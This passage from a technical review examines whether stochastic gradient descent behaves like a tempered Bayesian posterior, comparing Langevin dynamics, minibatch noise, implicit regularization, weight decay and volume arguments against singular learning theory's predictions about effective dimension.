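One could reply that different optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in different ways. Levine points to Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But if learning in steps and learning everything at once can both count as approximately Bayesian, then seeing steps is no evidence that training trades λ off against fit.

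## Gradient noise as temperature: when SGD resembles a tempered posterior

Gradient flow stops at the first minimum it reaches, but SGD keeps moving if different batches give different gradients there. If these fluctuations acted like thermal noise, with equal strength in every direction, SGD would eventually spread over weight space like a tempered posterior, and would trade effective dimension against fit as a posterior does.

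### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with random noise of equal strength in all directions:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with many tiny steps, and T is the temperature. Imagine a great many copies of a network that all follow this equation, and let p(w) be their density at w. The gradient carries copies downhill, which produces a flow of −p∇L. The noise spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones, which produces a flow of −T∇p. The two flows cancel everywhere if

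p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T).

With a flat prior, the posterior after n examples is proportional to exp(−nL(w)). The long-run distribution is therefore the posterior if T = 1/n, and a tempered posterior at other temperatures. A penalty on large weights in the loss acts as a Gaussian prior.

The same distribution minimises the thermodynamic free energy U − TS, where U is the average loss and S is the entropy, a measure of how widely the weights are spread. For any distribution q,

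U(q) − T S(q) = −T log Z + T D(q‖p), with Z = ∫ exp(−L(w)/T) dw.

The divergence D(q‖p) is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so p gives the minimum. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for networks whose output does not depend on the length of the weight vector. For a learning rate η and gradient noise of variance σ² in each direction, the temperature is ησ²/2.

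Effective dimension enters through Z. By the volume argument behind Watanabe's formula, the minimum of U − TS is roughly

L(w₀) + λ T log(1/T),

so 1/T takes the place of the number of examples. In the earlier example, where solution B had a loss 0.01 lower than A's but an LLC of 15 instead of 10, the long-run distribution would switch from A to B as T fell below 1/4,170.

The noise variance σ² depends on the batch size but hardly on the size of the dataset, so with the same learning rate and batch size, the temperature is about the same for 1,000 examples as for 100,000. Langevin dynamics would then trade fit for lower dimension at a rate that does not change with the amount of data. To make the rate change as it does in the posterior, the experimenter would have to scale the learning rate as 1/n or the batch size as n.

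Lowering the learning rate during training also lowers the temperature, an effect that a constant learning rate does not have. If the weights stayed close to the long-run distribution throughout, they would pass through the same switches as a posterior does when its dataset grows. Loss would fall while effective dimension rose, as in the ordering claim.

All of this depends on reaching the long-run distribution, which can take a very long time if a barrier separates two solutions. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) relates the equilibrium quantities of singular learning theory to the time Langevin dynamics takes to move between two singular wells. In equilibrium, crossings in the two directions balance, so the average stay in each well is proportional to its probability. If the wells have equal loss but their λ differs by ½, then at a temperature of 0.001 the average stay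 in the more degenerate well is about 32 times as long, ignoring constants. But a barrier of height 0.02 multiplies both stays by about e²⁰, or 500 million.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the same difficulty in terms of the order of two limits, infinite training time and zero noise. Taking infinite training time first gives the zero-temperature limit of the posterior, whereas taking zero noise first gives gradient flow, which can stay in a local minimum forever.

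### SGD near a quadratic minimum

The best-known result linking SGD itself to a posterior is by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They make four assumptions about SGD with a constant learning rate. The gradient noise is Gaussian, its covariance is constant near the minimum, the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and the loss is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum, whose covariance Σ satisfies

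ΣA + AΣ = (η/b) C,

where A is the curvature matrix of the loss, C is the covariance of the gradient for single examples, and b is the batch size.

In the one-weight model from the first section, A and C are both one, so the variance of the weight under SGD is η/2b. The posterior variance is about 1/n. The table compares the two variances for batches of 20 examples.

| Examples | Width of posterior | Width of SGD's distribution at η = 0.04 | Learning rate that would match the posterior |
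|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.0004 |

With a fixed learning rate, SGD behaves as if every dataset had 1,000 examples. Mandt and colleagues prove that, in a model with d weights, SGD comes closest to the posterior when the learning rate is 2bd/(n Tr C), where Tr C is the total variance of the gradient. This learning rate falls as 1/n, as in the table.

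Finite steps add an error. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) gives the exact variance for a quadratic loss with equal noise in all directions. In a direction with curvature h, the variance is 1/(1 − ηh/2) times the continuous-time value. The excess is 2% in the table, but 100% when ηh is one. The error can be much larger when the loss is not quadratic. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a result by Roberts and Tweedie that, for some polynomial losses with degenerate critical points, Langevin sampling with finite steps never converges to the intended distribution.

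With more than one weight, no learning rate may make SGD reproduce the posterior. Suppose a model has one direction with curvature 1 and another with curvature 0.01. If the model is correct and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the gradient noise covariance C equals the Hessian A at the minimum. SGD's distribution is then equally wide in both directions, whereas the posterior is ten times wider in the flatter one.

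This difference affects what SGD could be trading against fit. Under Langevin dynamics, each curved direction adds T/2 to the average loss, however steep it is, so the total rise is proportional to the number of curved directions. Under SGD with C = A, a direction with curvature h adds ηh/4b. The steep direction adds a hundred times as much as the flat one, and the total depends on the sum of the curvatures rather than their number.

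Mandt and colleagues correct for uneven noise by multiplying each gradient by the matrix (2b/n)C⁻¹ instead of a single learning rate. Under the same four assumptions, SGD then samples from the exact posterior. They ran SGD with and without such corrections on linear and logistic regression, and the spread of the weights closely matched their predictions. Ordinary neural network training doesn't include this correction.

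The fourth assumption fails at a degenerate minimum, because nothing pulls the weights back along an exactly flat direction. Noise in that direction makes the weights wander without limit, so they have no long-run distribution, and without noise they stay where they started. Even where the assumptions hold, the result supports none of the three claims, because all the weights it covers lie in one bowl with one value of λ. Mandt and colleagues also point out that the time to leave a bowl is typically exponential in the height of the barrier, and that their assumptions often fail early in training, while the weights are still approaching a minimum.

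Later work often goes further. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats a tempered posterior as the equilibrium of SGD, though it assumes non-degenerate noise. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) is more cautious. It uses Langevin dynamics as a tractable model, which differs from SGD because it runs in continuous time and has even noise. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that training is generally not "simple thermal relaxation", because the noise of SGD is very uneven and changes from place to place.

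### Energy, entropy and flat directions

*Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) applies the idea to the choice between minima, treating the loss as the energy, the width of a minimum as what determines its entropy, and a shortage of data as the temperature. When data are scarce, a wide minimum can be a better choice than a deeper, narrower one. The paper also argues that correlations in the gradient noise bias SGD towards wide minima. It illustrates its account with an image classifier and a linear network, for which it derives the relation between entropy and the error on new data.

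The mistake is in how the paper calculates entropy. It uses the quadratic approximation, in which a direction with curvature h adds −½ log h to the entropy, and assumes that no curvature is zero. Chen and colleagues call this an incorrect application of the approximation, which gives infinite entropy to the flat directions of a neural network. The approximation also fails for nearly flat directions. A curvature of 10⁻⁶ adds 6.9 to the entropy and a curvature of 10⁻¹² adds 13.8, but the two should add the same amount, because with 10,000 examples and weights of ordinary size, neither direction noticeably affects the fit.

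Chen and colleagues see internal model selection as the correct form of the competition, with λ log n replacing the curvature term. This corrects the account of the posterior but does not show that SGD follows the posterior. If correlated noise biases SGD towards wide minima, that bias would be a departure from Langevin dynamics.

### Drifting along the zero-loss set

Larsson's analysis, which the first section mentioned as evidence on tie-breaking, does handle degenerate minima. It follows Langevin dynamics at very low temperature, starting from weights with zero loss. The simplest illustration is the loss

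V = x₁⁴x₂²,

which is zero on both axes. Near a point on the horizontal axis, away from the origin, x₁ is roughly constant and the loss grows like x₂², so λ = ½. Near a point on the vertical axis, the loss grows like x₁⁴, so λ = ¼. The origin also has λ = ¼.

Suppose that the process starts on the horizontal axis at x₁ = 1. The second coordinate fluctuates rapidly around zero, within a channel whose width is proportional to √T/x₁². The channel widens towards the origin, so there is more room on that side, and random motion carries the process that way more often than the other. Larsson averages over the fast fluctuations and obtains, heuristically,

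dx₁ = −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dB,

with time in units in which the noise has a fixed strength. The pull towards the origin grows without limit as x₁ shrinks. It follows from this equation that the process reaches the origin after an average time of ½.

At the origin it joins the vertical axis and never returns to the horizontal one. A pull of strength 1/(2x₂) still draws it towards the origin, but this is too weak to hold it in place. So it keeps moving up and down the vertical axis, through weights that all have λ = ¼.

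Capture is permanent only in the zero-temperature limit. At a positive temperature, some of the long-run distribution remains on the less degenerate axis. If the weights are confined to the square between −1 and 1, the calculated share with |x₁| above ½ is about 18% at T = 0.01 and 5% at T = 0.0001.

The general theorem covers any non-negative analytic loss. Larsson groups the zero-loss weights by λ and multiplicity m, and finds a candidate for the limiting random motion within each group. The proof uses the Dirichlet form, an integral that determines the motion. For a test function f, this is the integral of the squared slope of f, weighted by exp(−V/T). When multiplied by T^(−λ) (log 1/T)^(1−m), it converges to a similar integral over the group alone. The same powers appear in the free energy formula.

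Inside the region under study, this motion can leave a group only by reaching a more degenerate one. This suggests that the weights pass through increasingly degenerate groups until they reach the most degenerate one accessible along a continuous path of zero-loss weights. The posterior is not restricted to such paths, so it would also favour a more degenerate group on the far side of a barrier.

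Larsson's result supports the tie-breaking claim for Langevin dynamics but does not address the trade-off claim, because the loss is constant along the limiting motion. The argument also applies to a connected set of local minima, but only at one level of loss. Larsson does not prove that the process converges to the candidate motion, nor join the motions in different groups into one. The result requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and noise that is equally strong in all directions. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2026), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, study a broader class of noise and find that its structure changes the form of the limiting motion.

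The drift is also slow. In Larsson's setting, one unit of time corresponds to 1/η² steps. With a gradient noise variance of 2 in each direction, moving from x₁ = 1 to the origin takes an average of 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 500,000 steps at 0.001. With a hundredth of that variance, it would take a hundred times as long.

### When the batch noise disappears

Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, tested ordinary SGD on landscapes of this kind. Each model has one or two weights and multiplies its input by a polynomial in those weights. The targets contain random noise. Corlouer ran many SGD trajectories and compared their endpoints with the posterior. The minima compared all had the same loss, so the experiments only show where SGD ends up among minima that fit equally well.

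SGD agreed with the posterior in two of the four cases:

- One weight, with a sharp quadratic minimum and a degenerate one. With a large enough learning rate, the trajectories left the sharp minimum at a constant rate until almost all were in the degenerate one.
- Two weights, with a line of minima that is flat along its length but curved across it. The trajectories moved along the line to its most degenerate point, slowing down as they approached.
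- One weight, with two minima that are both degenerate, one more than the other. No trajectory escaped from the less degenerate minimum, while the posterior concentrated on the more degenerate one.
- Two weights, with a line of minima that has no curvature in any direction. The trajectories stayed spread out along the line, although no barrier separated them from the more degenerate point where the posterior concentrated.

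For models that are linear in the input, Corlouer shows that the covariance of SGD's noise is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point. To leading order, there is therefore no noise in a flat direction, and SGD can move along it only indirectly. The noise first pushes the weights in a curved direction, to a point where the gradient has a component along the flat one.

Larsson's example contains both kinds of line. It becomes a model of Corlouer's type if the prediction is x₁²x₂ times the input and the targets are pure noise. The gradient for each example is then proportional to the slope of x₁²x₂. This slope is zero on the vertical axis, so every batch has a zero gradient and SGD stays exactly where it is, whereas Langevin dynamics would keep moving. On the horizontal axis, batch noise moves x₂, and a rough calculation gives an average pull on x₁ of η²s²x₁³ per step, where s² is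 the variance of the batch noise at x₁ = 1. This pull fades near the origin, unlike Larsson's.

| From x₁ = 1, with η = 0.01 and noise variance 2 | Steps with equal noise in both directions | Steps with batch noise |
|---|---|---|
| To x₁ = 0.5 | 3,750 | 7,500 |
| To x₁ = 0.25 | 4,700 | 37,500 |

So batch noise can favour more degenerate weights without reaching the ones the posterior prefers. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) likewise lists getting stuck along degenerate directions as one way SGD differs from a Bayesian learner.

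SGD also escaped from a sharp minimum differently from Langevin dynamics. Corlouer moved the two minima further apart, which made the sharp minimum sharper and the barrier higher. The higher barrier should have trapped a Langevin process for longer, but SGD escaped more easily because a sharper minimum has more batch noise. Corlouer's models have at most two weights, and it is not known exactly when the link between noise and the Hessian holds in realistic networks.

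### Slowed diffusion in larger networks

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, start from the observation that a trained network's weights often move more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. In ordinary diffusion, the typical distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time, so it increases tenfold when the time increases a hundredfold. They find that late in training the distance grows as a smaller power of time, and they compare SGD to a fluid seeping through porous rock.

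Two numbers describe the seepage. One is the LLC. The other, the spectral dimension d_s, measures how fast SGD spreads into the low-loss volume around a point, which it does in proportion to t^(d_s/2). Borrowing a relation from the physics of porous media, they take the distance travelled to be proportional to

t^(d_s/2λ).

The table shows some of their measurements. The first two networks are small language models trained further on the data they had already learned. The third is an image network fine-tuned with SGD for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

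| Network | λ | d_s | Growth in distance when time grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 4.7 times |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 9.6 times |
| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | 1.02 times |

The power law fits well, explaining at least 98% of the variation in log distance for every network of this kind that they report. But the fit is not evidence that λ controls the motion. They fit the exponent, d_s/(2λ), to the measured distances and multiply it by 2λ to get d_s, so any value of λ would give the same curve. Their prediction that d_s is at most λ doesn't test the role of λ either, because it holds whenever the fitted exponent is at most one half, whatever the value of λ.

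From this picture they derive a long-run distribution. They replace SGD's uneven noise by a single diffusion coefficient,

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where ξ is the length scale over which they average the landscape. If D is constant within a region, and in suitable units, the long-run distribution there is proportional to exp(−L(w)/D). This is the Langevin result with D as the temperature, and therefore a tempered posterior. They interpret the tempering as a correction for places that SGD cannot easily reach.

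The derivation needs large batches, a small learning rate and a steady state. Hennick and De Baerdemacker qualify the steady-state claim with "if it exists" in the abstract published at ICLR 2026. The derivation also needs the noise to be roughly equal in all directions, and their argument for this seems weak. They assume noise proportional to the Hessian and prove that its difference from equal noise vanishes as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But the noise itself vanishes at the same rate, so it remains just as uneven relative to its size.

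Even if the assumptions hold, the result does not establish the trade-off claim. D is constant only where λ is, so the formula compares weights within a region of constant λ, not solutions with different values of λ. Neither D nor the exponent of the long-run distribution contains the number of examples, n. It enters only when SGD's distribution is raised to the power nD to give the posterior.

They tested the conversion on the "moons" dataset, where the task is to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They trained 500 copies of a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units on the same 512 points, starting each copy from different random weights. Each run lasted 200 epochs, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01. After discarding runs that had not converged, they sorted the solutions into clusters. To approximate the posterior, they ran SGLD from the SGD solutions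 with the lowest loss and LLC, drawing 1,000 samples per run.

SGD favoured one cluster more strongly than SGLD did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions over clusters almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, ξ was chosen by checking how well different values fitted the SGD results, and the SGLD runs started at solutions that SGD had found, so they could easily miss parts of the posterior that SGD never reaches. The close agreement is therefore a weaker test than it appears. The choice of ξ also reverses the paper's interpretation that a lower LLC means faster diffusion, because for ξ below one the formula gives slower diffusion.

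The SGD solutions tended to have low LLCs, which fits the tie-breaking claim. But supporting that claim would require knowing how common low LLCs are among all solutions with the same loss. Training was also probably too short to reach a steady state. With 512 points and batches of 128, 200 epochs is only 800 steps. The influence of the initial weights along a direction with curvature h takes about 1/(ηh) steps to fade, so it would still have been strong in any direction with curvature below about 0.125.

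### Measuring the temperature of SGD

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, try to infer the temperature from training instead of assuming it. They trained convolutional networks with 8 or 64 channels on CIFAR-10, using a batch size of 128 and many fixed learning rates. Each run lasted 1.6 million steps. Only the 64-channel network could memorise all the training images. After every step they rescaled the weights to a fixed length, so that changes in length would not alter the effective learning rate.

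For each learning rate, they measured the average loss U and estimated the entropy S from the distances between 1,000 successive positions of the weights. The temperature T is the slope dU/dS, the extra loss per extra unit of entropy. At that temperature, the run with the given learning rate has the lowest U − TS of all the runs. This is true by construction, so the test is whether the slope exists over a wide range of learning rates and rises with the learning rate.

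In the smaller network, loss and entropy both settled at higher values for higher learning rates, and the inferred temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. The exceptions were runs at the very smallest learning rates, which had not reached a steady state after 1.6 million steps, and at the largest, where the weights moved almost at random.

These results show that SGD at a higher learning rate ends up with a worse fit and a wider spread of weights. That resembles the first half of the trade-off claim, but high entropy is not the same as low effective dimension, and the experimenters varied the learning rate instead of the amount of data. A rising temperature also doesn't show that the weights follow exp(−L/T). The method would give a rising temperature in a quadratic bowl with uneven noise too, although the distribution there is not a tempered posterior. In that case, Mandt and colleagues'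 result gives an excess loss proportional to η and an entropy that grows as (d/2) log η, so the slope dU/dS is proportional to η.

The larger network behaved the same way at moderate learning rates, between about 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, loss and entropy kept falling together and the inferred temperature fell towards zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute this to the gradients of individual examples, which are all zero when a network fits every example perfectly. The gradients then no longer vary between batches, so the noise disappears. At zero temperature, the entropy term vanishes and SGD only minimises the loss. The runs at low learning rates had still not settled when the experiment ended after 1.6 million steps, or about 4,100 passes through the training images.

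## Finite steps, minibatch noise and weight decay: what SGD penalises instead

Langevin dynamics leaves out SGD's finite step size and the variation of its noise across weight space. These two features move the weights in predictable directions, even among solutions that fit equally well. To first order, they act like a penalty on the size of the gradient. This penalty lowers effective dimension in some networks and leaves it unchanged in others.

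### The effect of a finite step

Let g be the gradient and H the Hessian at weights θ. Gradient flow keeps adjusting to the slope as it moves, so after a time η it reaches

θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg,

up to terms of order η³. One step of gradient descent reaches θ − ηg. We can look for a slightly different loss, L + ηR, whose gradient flow ends where the step does. The extra term moves the endpoint by −η²∇R, which cancels the difference if ∇R = ½Hg. Since the gradient of |g|² is 2Hg, R must be ¼|g|². Gradient descent therefore follows, with an error of order η³ per step, the gradient flow of

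L + (η/4)|∇L|².

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this correction in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. In the one-weight model from the first section, a step with η = 0.1 multiplies the distance to the best weight by 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by 0.9048, and gradient flow on the corrected loss multiplies it by 0.9003. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same comparison in an experiment to recover the coefficient from observed steps.

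The correction is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it cannot move full-batch gradient descent out of a minimum. It only changes the path, and therefore which minimum training reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b. The values of a and b that fit the data perfectly form a curve, and larger learning rates led to points on it with a smaller a² + b², where the loss is flatter. From this and experiments on image networks, they concluded that gradient descent favours flat minima.

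### Averaging over batches

SGD takes each step on the loss of one batch. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, apply the correction to each batch and average the result, which they call the entropic loss:

F = L + (η/4) × (average squared gradient of a batch).

For batches of b independent examples, the average squared gradient is |∇L|² plus 1/b times the variance of the gradient across examples. At a minimum of L, the variance term is still positive unless every example has zero gradient. Among equally good fits, SGD should therefore drift towards those where individual examples have small gradients. Despite its name, this penalty is not the entropy S of the previous section, which measured how widely the weights spread out.

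The penalty also differs from a penalty on effective dimension. When the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian, as in the previous section's example, the penalty at a minimum is η/4b times the sum of the curvatures. Suppose one minimum has a single curved direction with curvature 100, and another has ten curved directions, each with curvature 1. The first has λ = ½ and the second has λ = 5, so the posterior favours the first if they fit equally well. The sums of the curvatures are 100 and 10, so the entropic loss favours the second.

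SGD also weights its penalty against fit differently. Per example, the posterior's penalty is (log n)/n for each unit of λ, while SGD's factor η/4b does not contain n.

### Learning the identity

In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) test the entropic loss on a task with infinitely many best solutions. A network has to reproduce its input x, but the training labels are x plus random noise. The network has two linear residual layers, each of which adds its output to its input. In one dimension the prediction is w₂w₁x, where w₁ and w₂ are each one plus a trainable weight. Every point on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 fits equally well, including (1, 1), where both trainable weights are zero.

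When the inputs and noise have variance one, the average squared gradient of an example on the hyperbola is 4(w₁² + w₂²), which is 17 at (2, ½) and 8 at (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of one, SGD quickly reached the hyperbola and then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started.

We can track the drift through w₁² − w₂², which gradient flow conserves. If r is the prediction error on an example, SGD adds 2ηrx·w₂ to w₁ and 2ηrx·w₁ to w₂, so each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − 4η²r²x². On the hyperbola the error is the label noise, so at η = 0.01 the difference shrinks by an average of 0.04% per step. Starting from (2, ½), it falls to a tenth of its initial value in about 5,800 steps. Without label noise the error would be zero on the hyperbola and the drift would stop.

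All these points have the same LLC. The loss rises quadratically across the hyperbola and is flat along it, so λ = ½ and m = 1 everywhere, and the leading terms of the free energy are the same for every solution. The constant term differs, but only mildly. With a flat prior, the posterior density along the curve is about 1.5 times as high at (1, 1) as at (2, ½), and more data do not increase this ratio.

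SGD also gives up a little fit. The minimum of F lies slightly off the hyperbola, at w₁w₂ ≈ 0.99 when η = 0.01. How far off it lies depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

In 16 dimensions, w₁ and w₂ become matrices whose product must be the identity. Arditi and colleagues found that when the label noise was equally strong in every output, SGD settled close to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the input without stretching it. Adding weight decay moved both layers close to the identity.

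Unequal noise changes the solution. If the first layer scales a direction by a and the second scales it back by 1/a, the part of the penalty that depends on a is proportional to a² + v/a², where v is the noise variance in that direction. This is smallest at a = v^(1/4). With variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the first layer should scale one direction by 1.12 and the other by 0.80. SGD followed this rule closely over nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. The average error in the first layer's matrix of squared scale factors was between 0.5% and 4.8%, whereas assuming identity layers would give an error of 58.5%. Weight decay moved the scale factors only part of the way towards one. In networks with three to five layers, only the first and last layers showed the pattern of the noise.

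Arditi and colleagues then wrote each trainable matrix as a product of two matrices, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. If both factors are zero, every example has a zero gradient, so the penalty vanishes. SGD drove the factored weights towards zero without weight decay, while unfactored networks that started with the same residual maps kept nonzero weights. ReLU networks behaved similarly.

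None of these preferences is for a lower LLC. In the unfactored network, the loss rises quadratically in 256 directions at every solution and is flat in the other 256, so λ is always 128. λ is also 128 when the factored weights collapse to zero, although the collapse looks more like simplification because the loss has no curvature in any direction there. A change of coordinates turns the loss near zero into that of a linear network with 16 inputs, 32 hidden units and 16 outputs, for which Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 128.

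If repeated runs end at the same one of many equally good solutions, SGD is breaking ties, but the reason may have nothing to do with effective dimension. Here, changing the label noise moves SGD to a different solution that computes the same function and has the same λ.

Arditi and colleagues prove which solutions minimise the penalty on the set of perfect fits, but not that SGD converges to them. The theory's predictions were noticeably worse when the inputs also had unequal variances, along axes not aligned with those of the noise, and smaller learning rates did not help.

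### Whether SGD prefers flat minima

The same analysis bears on the popular idea that SGD favours flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measures sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and calculates it at the minimum of the entropic loss in deep linear networks. If label noise is equal across outputs, the penalty is proportional to sharpness, and SGD should end at the flattest solution. If the noise is unequal, SGD can reduce the penalty by making the noisier outputs less sensitive to the weights, even if the less noisy outputs become more sensitive.

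For a two-layer network learning the identity in two dimensions, their formula predicts a solution 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest one when the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other. With a ratio of a hundred, the predicted solution is 18 times as sharp as the flattest. All these solutions have λ = 2.

Xu and colleagues found that more unequal label noise also led to sharper solutions in small nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which is evidence that batch noise caused it. They suggest that label noise may be very unequal in language modelling, because a word like "the" is much easier to predict than most nouns.

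The result holds to first order in the learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues derive the next term of the expansion and find that it does favour flatter solutions, so SGD may behave differently at large learning rates.

### Noise that switches weights off

In some models, gradient noise removes weights or units from use. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies a model whose prediction is the sum of wₖ²xₖ over many inputs xₖ. The correct answer uses only a few of the weights, and there are far fewer examples than weights. Each training step adds fresh random noise to the label, which multiplies every weight by a random factor.

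Suppose this factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. One increase and one decrease together multiply the weight by 0.99, so a typical weight shrinks towards zero even though the average over many runs stays the same. The noise acting on the weight shrinks with it, so the weight stays near zero. Weights that the data support don't shrink to zero, because the gradient pushes them back up.

HaoChen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable schedule of learning rates, this procedure recovers the correct sparse solution even from large starting weights. Plain gradient descent from the same start finds a dense solution that generalises poorly, and adding Langevin noise does not fix this. In an image network trained with large batches, label noise improved validation accuracy by around 15%, compared with about 2% for Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions.

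But fewer active weights need not mean a lower LLC. Suppose the correct weights are all zero and there are at least three times as many weights as examples. Each of the n examples imposes one condition on a perfect fit, so dense fits have an LLC of λ = n/2. A short calculation gives the same value for the all-zero solution. Label noise thus selects a sparse solution even though the leading Bayesian terms do not favour it.

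*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to hidden units. Under both SGD and gradient flow, units with zero weights usually stay at zero and identical units stay identical. Noise can also pull the weights towards these states, as it does in the sparse model.

For a single weight, zero attracts SGD if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss and D measures the strength of the gradient noise, which is zero at zero and grows on either side. The condition can hold even if L″(0) is negative, so SGD can settle at a saddle or a maximum of the training loss. In such a case it accepts a worse fit in return for fewer active units, which is the first half of the trade-off claim.

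The second half requires the exchange rate to depend on the amount of data. In a two-layer linear network with aligned starting weights, Chen, Kunin and colleagues find that SGD never learns a mode whose strength is below ηζ²/2, where ζ is the amplitude of the gradient noise. In the earlier network with ten units per layer and output noise of 10, a second mode of strength s adds 2 to λ, so the posterior includes it once ns²/200 exceeds 2 log n. The table compares the two thresholds for ζ = 10 and η = 0.01.

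| Examples | Weakest second mode the posterior includes | Weakest mode SGD learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.66 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

SGD learns modes that the posterior leaves out when there are 1,000 examples, but fails to learn modes that the posterior includes when there are 100,000. The two thresholds would move together only if the experimenter lowered the learning rate roughly in proportion to √(log n / n). This comparison is as heuristic as the earlier one for gradient flow.

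Chen, Kunin and colleagues also looked for collapse in two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many units in the same layer had nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units. Staying longer at a learning rate of 0.1 before dropping to 0.01 also left fewer, although the training loss had levelled off long before the drop. The longer runs also reached higher test accuracy.

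This is some evidence for tie-breaking in realistic networks, when dimension is measured by the number of distinct units. However, changing the batch size had complicated effects that a simple dependence on η/b does not predict.

### Weight decay and one-way jumps

Weight decay alone acts like a Gaussian prior, but combined with SGD it can produce moves that no posterior sampler would make. In a three-layer linear network where each layer contributes the same weight w to a mode of strength s, the gradient raises a small w at a rate of sw², while weight decay of strength κ lowers it at a rate of κw. The weight therefore shrinks whenever it is below κ/s, which is 0.01 when κ = 0.01 and s = 1.

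Different batches give different estimates of s. If no estimate exceeds 10, a weight below 0.001 shrinks at every step, so an unlucky series of batches can push an active mode below this threshold and it will never recover. A two-layer network has no such threshold, because its growth and decay rates are both proportional to w.

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs*, prove that in linear networks with at least two hidden layers, SGD can jump from any minimum to one of lower rank but cannot jump back. They also observed such jumps in experiments. Under Langevin dynamics, by contrast, noise can restore a lost mode. Wang and Jacot conclude that approximating SGD by a continuous random process may be inadequate, since this appears to miss the one-way jumps.

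The lower-rank solution may fit worse. If training continued forever at fixed settings, SGD would keep losing modes, however many examples supported them. The chance of a jump depends on how much batches of a given size differ, and this variation hardly changes as the dataset grows.

### How long these effects take

In the two-weight identity network, batches of b examples shrink w₁² − w₂² by about 4η²/b per step. The total effect therefore depends on the sum of η²/b over all steps, which can stay tiny throughout training at low learning rates. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, propose the same sum as a measure of how quickly SGD loses its dependence on the starting weights.

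They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different scales. With an initial learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the networks reached over 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made almost no difference. In the two-weight network, the same settings would shrink w₁² − w₂² by only about 0.1% in 300 epochs and 2% in 5,000.

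At such settings, the starting weights determine which of several equally good fits training reaches, and the noise has little influence. Under stronger settings, the gap in test accuracy between starting scales shrank. It fell to 0.3 percentage points with an initial learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.01, and disappeared under a standard recipe with a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation.

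## Volume in weight space: whether the architecture does the selecting

Even before training, a network with random weights is more likely to compute some functions than others, because some functions come from a large share of all weight settings and others from a tiny share. Building on this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022: among weights that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up far more volume than those that do not. If so, almost any method that finds a fit would tend to find a simple one that generalises, and generalisation would be due mostly to the architecture.

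### Why simple functions take up more room

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, explain the extra volume with a construction. If a ReLU network has ten units per layer and a function needs only two of them, strongly negative biases can switch off the other eight in each layer. Of the 100 weights between two adjacent layers, 80 come from switched-off units, so they can take any value. The other 20 must stay close to particular values. A function that needs five units per layer leaves only 50 weights free. If each constrained weight must stay within a hundredth of its range, then by this count the simpler function has 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰, times as much volume for each pair of adjacent layers.

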